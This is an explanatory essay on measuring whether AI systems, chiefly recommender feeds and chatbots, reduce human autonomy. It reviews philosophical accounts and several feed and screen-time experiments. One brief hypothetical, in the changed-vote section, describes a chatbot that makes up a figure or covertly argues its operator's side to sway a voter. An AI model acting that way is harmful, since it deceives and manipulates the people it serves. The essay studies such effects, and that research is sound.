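# How to measure whether interacting with an AI system reduces human autonomy

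## What losing autonomy means and what a measure would have to show

Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgments and values and to act on them. It is a central idea in moral and political philosophy, medical ethics and education, and in recent years people have often worried that software reduces it. Recommender systems, which choose and rank what people see on social media feeds, may shape what their users like. Chatbots may talk people into opinions, or do so much of their thinking for them that they get worse at it. Professionals who use decision aids, such as programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans, may accept the output without judging for themselves.

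Researchers have run a fair number of experiments related to these worries, but almost all of them measure outcomes related to autonomy rather than autonomy itself. These outcomes include changed opinions, regret about an evening spent scrolling, wrong answers copied from a machine, and weakened skills. How much we can learn about autonomy from them depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about that.

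### Three accounts of autonomy

Autonomy concerns whether people's desires are their own, while freedom concerns whether anything stops people from acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes this distinction and adds that people can be autonomous in general but not in one area of life, as with some addicted smokers. It also separates basic autonomy, which nearly all adults have, from an ideal that few people ever reach. Nobody expects a chatbot to take away a user's basic standing as a responsible adult, so a measure would have to detect partial losses in particular areas of life.

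The most influential account of what makes a desire one's own comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later philosophers applied his account to autonomy. He distinguishes between people's desires to act and their desires about those desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or get on with one's work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to move him to take it.

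Frankfurt then compares two addicts who both give in every time. One hates his addiction and fights it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never cared which of his desires he acts on. Only the unwilling addict can sensibly complain that "a force other than his own" makes him take the drug, because he has sided with his desire not to take it. A researcher studying social media could similarly ask whether people want to be moved by the urge that keeps them scrolling.

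Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, applied a similar idea explicitly to autonomy. He argued that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints. He later dropped the requirement that they actually identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy in his revised view depended on the capacity to ask whether they do.

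Critics have raised two objections. The first is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. It might mean acknowledging the desire, which an addict can do with a craving he loathes, or it might mean approving of it, which is too strict because people have plenty of traits that are truly theirs and that they don't approve of. The second objection is a bigger problem for measuring autonomy. If a higher-order judgment is needed to justify a desire, something else is needed to justify that judgment, and a manipulator can influence both levels, so a thoroughly manipulated user would report no problem in a survey.

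John Christman's answer was to look at history. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that a brainwasher who does the job properly leaves behind a person whose desires fit together perfectly, so inner harmony proves little. He also concedes that nobody is self-made: everyone's values have outside causes. What counts is whether the person accepts how a desire came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions, which in plainer words say that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

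1. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. this lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In Christman's account, whether a preference is autonomous depends mostly on whether the person "would not have resisted had she attended" to how it formed. A study could test this by telling people how a system influenced them and then asking whether they accept the result. But the same method of influence could reduce one person's autonomy and leave another's intact, because for any method, however odd, Christman can imagine somebody who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. He also built the account for preferences and left open whether it extends to beliefs, while many persuasion experiments record beliefs,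 or opinions that mix belief with preference.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), also considered the options people have. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz's best-known example is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man decides for himself when to eat and sleep, perhaps contentedly, but has hardly any say in how his life goes.

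On this view, a researcher would have to examine the options a person is offered as well as the person. A feed that hid every political opinion except one could reduce its users' autonomy on the first day, before anyone's views had changed. Counting the options would not be enough, because philosophers disagree about which options matter and how good the range must be. Raz held that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range, and that the right standard is the best range rather than an adequate one.

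### Competence and authenticity

Empirical researchers don't need to wait for philosophers to agree on one account of autonomy, because most of the conditions philosophers have proposed fall into two families, competence and authenticity. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses these families to sort the ways AI might harm the people who make decisions with it. Competence is the ability to judge and act well in a domain without help. Authenticity is having values and preferences that one would endorse on reflection, knowing how they arose.

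AI can damage competence at the moment of use. AI systems mostly fail without recognisable signs, so their users can't tell when to go along and when to stop and check. By contrast, a shovel with a cracked handle looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise how MRI scans fail. Damage can also build up slowly, as people lose a skill or never acquire it. Loss of confidence also counts as damage to competence, because a doctor who has stopped trusting her own diagnoses may defer to the AI even when she would have been right.

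To illustrate a loss of authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is committed to fairness and uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she acts against her own values without knowing it. Over a longer period, her values may also gradually change. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, so Buijsman and colleagues require only that the person could in principle become aware of the change, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They expect this kind of damage to be harder to detect and repair than lost competence, which sometimes returns once the AI is gone.

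They also grant that some losses are fine. A programmer who writes worse code alone, but better code with an assistant than she ever did, may have made a good trade. They worry much more about losing control over decisions and values than about losing mental arithmetic or coding skills. The two kinds of loss overlap, since a programmer who can no longer read code can't check what the assistant wrote. But their concession means that a researcher can document a real fall in competence at one task without having shown that the person is less able to run her life.

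### One changed vote

Suppose a woman intends to vote for a local tax measure, talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes, and then votes against it. Her change of vote could have several explanations.

- The chatbot pointed out that the measure would cut the bus line she takes to work. She looked up the official text, found that this was true, and changed her mind. She learned something, and she is better able to act on her own values than she was before.
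- She had fourteen measures on the ballot and one free evening. She told the chatbot what she cares about and followed its suggestions, much as other voters follow a newspaper's guide. This is delegation, and it may be sensible if the chatbot applies her priorities well and she can still overrule it.
- The chatbot made up a figure, or its operator had set it to argue against the measure and to keep quiet about that. She would be furious to find out. This is manipulation.
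- She had read a newspaper article that morning and would have switched anyway.

The voter casts the same ballot in every case, and would quite possibly give the same answer if a pollster asked whether she stands by her vote, so asking only for her endorsement won't expose the manipulation. It is better to ask Christman's question, which is whether she would accept the change if she knew how it came about. That still leaves a hard intermediate case, in which a chatbot uses only true statements but chooses them all from one side. Many voters wouldn't mind this, just as they don't mind it in a campaign leaflet, but others would feel cheated.

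The reverse can also happen. After a year of asking the chatbot about everything, she might keep her original vote and opinions but no longer have the competence to work out a position by herself.

### What a researcher has to establish

From the example it follows that a measure of lost autonomy has to support three separate claims:

1. Something about the person changed, compared with a baseline.
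2. The AI system caused the change.
3. The change is of a kind that counts as a loss of autonomy.

The baseline is what the person would have thought, chosen or been able to do without the system. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the same person's answers before using the system or the answers of similar people who did not use it. The baseline includes other influences, since without the chatbot the voter would still have had leaflets, television and her brother-in-law.

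The standard way to test causation is random assignment, in which researchers decide by something like a coin toss who uses the system. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, measured or not, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the assignment. Without random assignment, a finding that heavy chatbot users think less critically could just mean that people who dislike hard thinking use chatbots more. Internal validity is the degree to which a study's design rules out such rival explanations. External validity is the degree to which its result holds for other people, places, systems and stretches of time. A clean experiment on students who spend half an hour with one chatbot can have high internal validity, but its result may not hold for office workers who have used a different chatbot for two years.

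Whether a change counts as a loss of autonomy is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Random assignment does not help establish construct validity. A perfect experiment could prove that a chatbot changed a voter's choice without showing whether she had learned something or been deceived. To determine that, researchers also need evidence about whether the information was true, whether she knew what the chatbot was set up to do, whether she would accept the change on learning how it happened, and how well she decides alone.

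Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the typical spread of people's scores. If test scores average 70 with an SD of 10, a fall of 2 points is 0.2 SD. If the scores are bell-shaped, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. In a group whose scores vary less, with an SD of 5, the same fall would be 0.4 SD. An effect in SD shows how large a change is relative to the differences between people, but not whether the change is a loss of autonomy.

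An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people receive it. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 randomly chosen people to switch off their feed, and 600 do. If switching off raises a score by 5 points for those 600 and nothing changes for the rest, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. Dropping the 400 who ignored the request would undo the randomization, because people who comply differ from people who don't. To recover the 5-point effect on those who switched off, researchers can instead divide 3 by 0.6, if they are willing to assume that the request affected people only through switching off and that nobody in the comparison group switched off.

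The existing studies use roughly six kinds of measure.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference shift | Tastes, opinions or values with and without exposure to a system | Learning, or persuasion by good reasons |
| Unwanted use | The gap between how much people use a system and how much they want to | Passing guilt about a habit they would choose to keep |
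| Reliance | How often people adopt an AI's output, above all when it is wrong | Reasonable trust in a system that is usually right |
| Decision reversal | A recorded decision that someone gives up for the AI's advice, or an AI-influenced choice that they later undo | Correcting one's own mistake |
| Deskilling | Unaided performance after a period of working with AI | Rustiness that soon wears off |
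| Conversation ratings | Disempowerment potential: how far a chat could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions | A worrying chat that had no effect on the user |

None of the six observes the range of options, so Raz's account goes largely untested.

### What policymakers lack

The gap between these measures and autonomy is a recognised problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on risks to human autonomy. It divides autonomy a little differently, into authenticity and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices), with competence underpinning both. According to the report, the effects are hard to evaluate partly because there is no consensus definition of autonomy for human-AI interaction, and partly because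 it is hard to assess in practice.

Data are also scarce. Companies hold the records of real conversations, and outside researchers have little access. Few studies follow people for long, especially people in sustained or socially complex relationships with chatbots. This makes it hard to tell whether someone is adjusting to a new tool or changing permanently. Bengio and colleagues consider that distinction especially important for children, whose skills and habits are still forming. They also say it is highly speculative that individual losses might add up to society-wide harm, and note that nobody has the methods to detect such harm.

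*Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) observes that European regulations often use the word autonomy although no one has agreed on a precise definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, presupposes a measure of something very close to autonomy, though it doesn't use the word. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead them to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

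Showing that someone made a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" requires a baseline and evidence that the system caused the change. The law counts "appreciably impairing" an informed decision as a loss, but the article gives no threshold for it. The wording covers both a person and a group of persons, which may matter a good deal because a randomised experiment can show that a chatbot shifted the vote by five people in every hundred, but not which five. Such evidence therefore supports a claim about a group much better than a complaint from one voter.

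## Recommendation algorithms switched on and off: effects on tastes and political views

Researchers look for preference shifts by changing what a recommender system shows a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with people who see the unaltered version. They have done this with star ratings, video menus and entire social media feeds. Sometimes the results don't clearly show that anyone's preferences have changed, let alone that anyone has lost autonomy.

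### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many shops and streaming services display a predicted rating, an estimate of how much a particular customer will like an item. For *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes, in which they falsified this prediction. A falsely high prediction raised people's own ratings and a falsely low one lowered them. Psychologists call this shift towards a number people have just seen anchoring. In the experiments, the effect was linear over a range of distortions, so doubling the distortion roughly doubled the shift.

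The viewers may have enjoyed the programmes more, or they may only have given them different ratings. Someone who can't decide whether a sitcom deserves three stars or four might choose the predicted rating and enjoy the sitcom exactly as much as before. That wouldn't affect her autonomy much yet. But the system learns from her rating, so its later recommendations will be based partly on its own prediction rather than on her taste.

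Removing the distortion afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that adjusting anchored ratings with an algorithm worked badly, most likely because anchoring varies so much across users and items. It is safer to collect baseline ratings before people see any prediction.

### Changed tastes and changed menus

Clicks are even harder to interpret than ratings. The number of clicks on a given kind of post is

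clicks = posts of that kind shown × chance of clicking on each one.

A person's clicks depend on what the recommender offers and on what she chooses from it, and her taste affects only the choice. Suppose a news app used to offer a reader two football stories and two about politics, and now offers three about football and one about politics. She will click on more football without liking it any better. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from CSSLab, a computational social science group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same difficulty with politics, where a one-sided viewing history could come from the algorithm or from the viewer.

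To separate the two, Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In the first three, participants watched a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations. They did this up to four times. Some got a balanced menu, in which two of the four videos shared the political slant of the one they had just watched, and others got a slanted menu, in which three did. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned one from either side.

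Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. These shifts don't necessarily mean that the algorithm narrowed people's tastes, because someone picking at random from the slanted menu would also favour their starting side. They would have a 75% chance of choosing a video from that side at the first choice. Each later menu leans towards the side of the last video chosen, so the chance falls to 62.5% at the second choice, about 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, which is 12 points above the 50% expected from the balanced menu. The conservatives' shift was therefore no bigger than random picking would produce, and the liberals' was half as big.

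A different comparison did show an effect of taste, because under both menus liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking blindly. If a recommender were changing tastes, this excess should grow over time by more than ordinary drift in tastes would explain. A five-video session is too short to test for that growth.

Another way to isolate the effect of recommendations is to replace the viewer with a bot. Liu and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which bots copied the browsing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extremist part of the history. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a study of YouTube's recommendations, as saying that people who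 followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than they typically do. This suggests that much radical viewing comes from what people choose, but it doesn't explain how they came to want it. Years of recommendations could be part of the reason.

Liu and colleagues also measured opinions directly, by surveying participants about a week before the session and again right after it. They scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In one of the three menu experiments, the slanted menu moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. They found no other significant effects of the menu on policy views, although the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed level,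 and the type of sequence made no difference to their opinions.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is a reason to doubt that the result extends to years of watching. Their short length is a weaker objection to the experiment itself. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal that published theirs and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds and that many of the experiments found effects. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out slow effects, or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

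The recommendations affected what people watched but mostly did not change their opinions. If anyone lost autonomy, it was in Raz's sense of having a poorer range of options, and the loss was mild, since one of the four videos still came from the other side.

### The null results of 2020

Academics ran the largest feed experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on both platforms around the 2020 US presidential election. One of these, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 users for three months. For a random half of them, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

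The treatment had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims, and affective polarization (feeling warmly towards one's own party and coldly towards the other). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

Their engagement data show how total clicks can mislead. The average user in the control group saw 143 like-minded posts a day, against 92 in the treated group. Even if the treated users had become 20% more likely to click on each one, their total clicks on such posts would have been almost a quarter lower. The actual results followed a similar pattern. Total comments and reshares on like-minded posts fell by 0.12 SD, while the rate per post seen rose by 0.13 SD. For posts from the other side, the total rose and the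 rate fell, so an analyst who counted only clicks would have wrongly concluded that users were becoming more favorable to the other side.

Even the rate is an imperfect measure of taste. The like-minded posts that still reached people were presumably the ones Facebook's system ranked highest for them, so they may have been better posts.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Participants then spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change again had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

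These experiments could only detect what changes when people who have used a feed for years get a different one for three months, so they don't establish that feed algorithms hardly affect political views. Similarly, finding lifelong smokers' lungs unchanged after three months without cigarettes would not show that smoking had been harmless. Nyhan and colleagues make a similar point and call for longer studies and studies of new users. But they also found no sign that the effect depended on how many years someone had been on Facebook, which counts somewhat against the idea that long prior use hid the algorithm's influence.

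A second problem is that everyone else's feed stayed the same. Suppose an algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians and journalists have learned to write them. A user switched to a chronological feed still sees those posts, only in a different order, and still hears them repeated by her friends. Both groups in the experiment are exposed to this influence, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. An experiment that changes only individual users' feeds can't measure this influence, however long it runs.

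The treatment was also weak, because political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw and people get political information from many other places. Opinions may also be unusually hard to move in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

The timing of a feed change can also affect behaviour. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes simulations of a switch to a chronological feed in each of 55 months between 2018 and 2022. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months, whereas the real switch in the 2020 experiment reduced engagement.

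### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Nyhan and colleagues also raised the possibility that removing something from a feed might not have the opposite effect of adding it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in one experiment. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users, recorded which feed each already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

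About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Assigning these people to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 SD and made their political opinions more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Views on the war in Ukraine moved 0.12 SD towards Russia's position, and policy priorities moved 0.11 SD towards those of conservatives. Party loyalty and affective polarization didn't change.

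The other 3,750 or so had been using the algorithmic feed. For them, assignment to the chronological feed changed the same index by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain the lack of a detectable effect, because this group was three times as large as the one in which the effect appeared.

The raw averages for two of the questions make the asymmetry easier to see.

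| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | Held anti-Zelensky views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

On these questions, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, while people who switched it off changed little.

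Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, and conservative activists were among those it favoured. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow such activists, by 0.18 SD. They still follow these accounts after the algorithm is switched off, so the posts should keep appearing. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This figure comes from a small subset of participants who installed a browser extension, and its confidence interval is wide.

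If this explanation is right, turning a recommender off does not restore the baseline, because the algorithm's influence persists in the accounts the user follows and perhaps in her opinions. The 2020 experiments would then be poor evidence of what feeds had done to people in earlier years. The explanation also fits a 2018 experiment, mentioned by Gauthier and colleagues, that reduced political polarization by getting people to leave Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

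The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups of users, because participants had picked their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences, but they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, and they give a desire for control as one example. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for chronological users and then, some weeks later, switch it off again for a random half of them.

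There is a fairly good case for calling this ordinary influence rather than lost autonomy. Participants pressed the follow button themselves. People also discover a columnist through a friend, subscribe and gradually adopt the columnist's views, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their lives. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats were largely unaffected, so the algorithm may mostly have strengthened existing leanings. The fact that a change lasts doesn't count against it either, since we hope that anything people learn will last.

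On the other hand, users could see what the algorithm added to their feeds much more easily than what it removed. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the algorithmic ones. Someone who follows three newspapers might reasonably assume she is seeing what they publish. This matters for Christman's test, because she could hardly attend to posts that never appeared. Those whose opinions moved had also declined to use this algorithm until researchers paid them to, so some of them might well object to its influence. We can't tell how many from the attitude scores.

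### Hostile posts moved up and down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds, which differ in hundreds of ways. Other studies have changed only one feature of a feed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

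The study lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline with no changes. Piccardi and colleagues then ran two parallel experiments. In one, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% relative to a control group. In the other, it added more flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

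Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that either change equals about three years of the long-run trend in American polarization. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so neither result is conclusive alone, but they are more convincing together because the effects went in opposite directions, as predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

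Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. People who don't notice a treatment can't tailor their answers to it, which is good for the experiment, but they also can't resist its influence, which is the most worrying detail for autonomy. Participants whose feelings grew warmer were as unaware as those whose feelings grew colder, so anyone who counts an unnoticed shift towards hostility as a loss of autonomy has to explain why an unnoticed shift towards friendliness isn't one. They could plausibly argue that people would endorse feeling less hostile if they knew how it had happened, but the thermometer doesn't measure whether they would.

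Another problem is that the control groups saw X's ordinary feed, which is also produced by a recommender system and contained plenty of hostile posts. The experiment therefore compares one recommender with another and can't show how people would feel without any. Even a chronological feed ranks posts, and it favours accounts that post a lot. The baseline for feeds may therefore have to be something like the system the user would have picked, rather than no system at all.

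In a later, much longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or to get one of five alternative algorithms. One algorithm moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another mixed in news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

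Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The two algorithms just described had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X.

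Small effects in this field are usually explained by the short duration of the experiments, but this study makes that explanation less convincing. Six months of treatment moved feelings by about as much as a week had in the experiment on hostile posts, although the algorithms and exact measures differed. Stray and colleagues think they probably captured the lasting effect, because users tend to take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. They still expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it didn't change the feeds of people outside the study. If a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts. Stray and colleagues have some evidence that less polarized users share less polarizing content, but the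 size of the combined effect is unknown.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD overall and by 0.068 SD with the algorithm that added news, which also did most to soften their feelings about their opponents. They might still endorse the change, as people can dislike a diet and be glad of the result. To find out, researchers would have to tell participants at the end which posts they had moved and why, and ask whether they would keep the new feed and stand by their new feelings.

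## Use that people do not want: screen-time limits, chatbot dependence and self-reports

The feed experiments recorded what people clicked on and what they thought, but mostly not what they wanted from their feeds. Other studies measure how far people's behaviour departs from their own wishes. Someone who means to spend twenty minutes on Instagram and spends two hours is a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because she has acted on a desire that she didn't want to act on.

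Researchers who compare people's actual use with the use they want don't have to decide how much scrolling is too much. But finding out what people want is difficult when they say one thing and do another.

### Separating habit from self-control problems

People may keep opening an app out of habit, because using it yesterday makes it more appealing today. Habit is not necessarily bad, since daily piano practice works in much the same way. People have a self-control problem, by contrast, when they use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

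In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to measure the two separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their smartphone use for several months in the spring and summer of 2020. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. At the start, 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount. Almost everyone else thought they used them too much, and on average these people wanted to cut back by 34%.

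To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, relative to the control group. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. These later reductions are more informative because many people with perfect self-control would also cut back while they were being paid.

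Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. But they hardly cut back in the three weeks between learning about the bonus and its start, although a weaker habit would have made the bonus easier to earn. They seem to have understood their habits but not considered them when deciding whether to cut back early.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most participants could "snooze" a limit they had reached, in many cases only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Nobody earned anything by setting limits, and someone happy with her use had no reason to restrict it. Yet 78% of the group had limits strict enough to matter in the last three weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On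 average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues also asked participants to predict their own use, after reminding them of their recent average and offering a reward for accuracy. The control group's predictions were about 6 minutes a day too low, which suggests that people slightly underestimate temptation. But prediction error alone isn't a good measure of unwanted use, because an addict can accurately predict use he doesn't want.

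### How 16% became 31%

The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The screen-time limits reduced use by only about half that much, and the rest of the estimate comes from an economic model of habit.

In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model treats this as the immediate effect of removing temptation. Using the apps less now also weakens the habit, which lowers use later. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, Allcott and colleagues estimated that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. The lower use that results weakens the habit further, so the long-run effect is

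24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153 minutes.

If this is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The 16% figure is therefore much better supported than the 31%, but it could still be too low. Limits that people can snooze probably leave some temptation in place, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave estimates above 31%.

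The larger number has reached policymakers through a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), which estimates that addiction drives about one-third of social media use. The brief recommends considering measures that would help people act on their own long-run preferences.

The experiment also has other limitations. The participants were volunteers, most had more free time because of the pandemic, and they set limits to match their ideal use with guidance from the surveys. They spent roughly half of the time the limits freed up on other apps on the same phone.

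According to the model, temptation makes an hour on the apps seem $1.09 more valuable in the moment than it did in advance. The resulting overuse costs the average participant only about 22 cents a day, which is consistent with the $4.20 that people would give up for three weeks of limits. These small amounts suggest that overuse was a nuisance for most participants rather than a compulsion that had taken over their lives, although a dollar value doesn't measure autonomy. The effect also varied widely between people. Temptation was estimated to add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

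The experiment's main limitation as evidence on whether AI reduces autonomy is that it never changed the apps themselves. It provides good evidence that people use their phones more than they want to, but it doesn't show that recommendation algorithms are the reason, since people also watch television and eat crisps against their better judgment. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of a feed and compare the gap between intended and actual use.

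### Posts that people click on and posts that they want

One study compared what users wanted with the individual posts a feed selected for them, rather than with the time they spent on it. Engagement-based algorithms rank posts by how likely people are to click on, share or like them. Economists call these actions revealed preferences, as distinct from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

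*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

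The comparison is between two ways of selecting posts, so it links the mismatch to the algorithm more directly than the screen-time experiment could. But "did not prefer" is a weak result, because people can fail to prefer the political posts an algorithm selects without objecting to them. Feeling worse after reading something doesn't show that it was unwanted either. Many people follow news about a war because they think they should know about it, and they would be annoyed if an app hid it to improve their mood.

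Milli and colleagues also examined the effect of ranking posts by stated preferences instead. The feed would contain less anger and hostility, but it might reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share. This complicates the use of a single measure of autonomy, because a feed that followed its users' stated wishes more closely would do better by the standard of this section but possibly worse by Raz's, which also requires an adequate range of options.

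### Chatbots that people want more and like less

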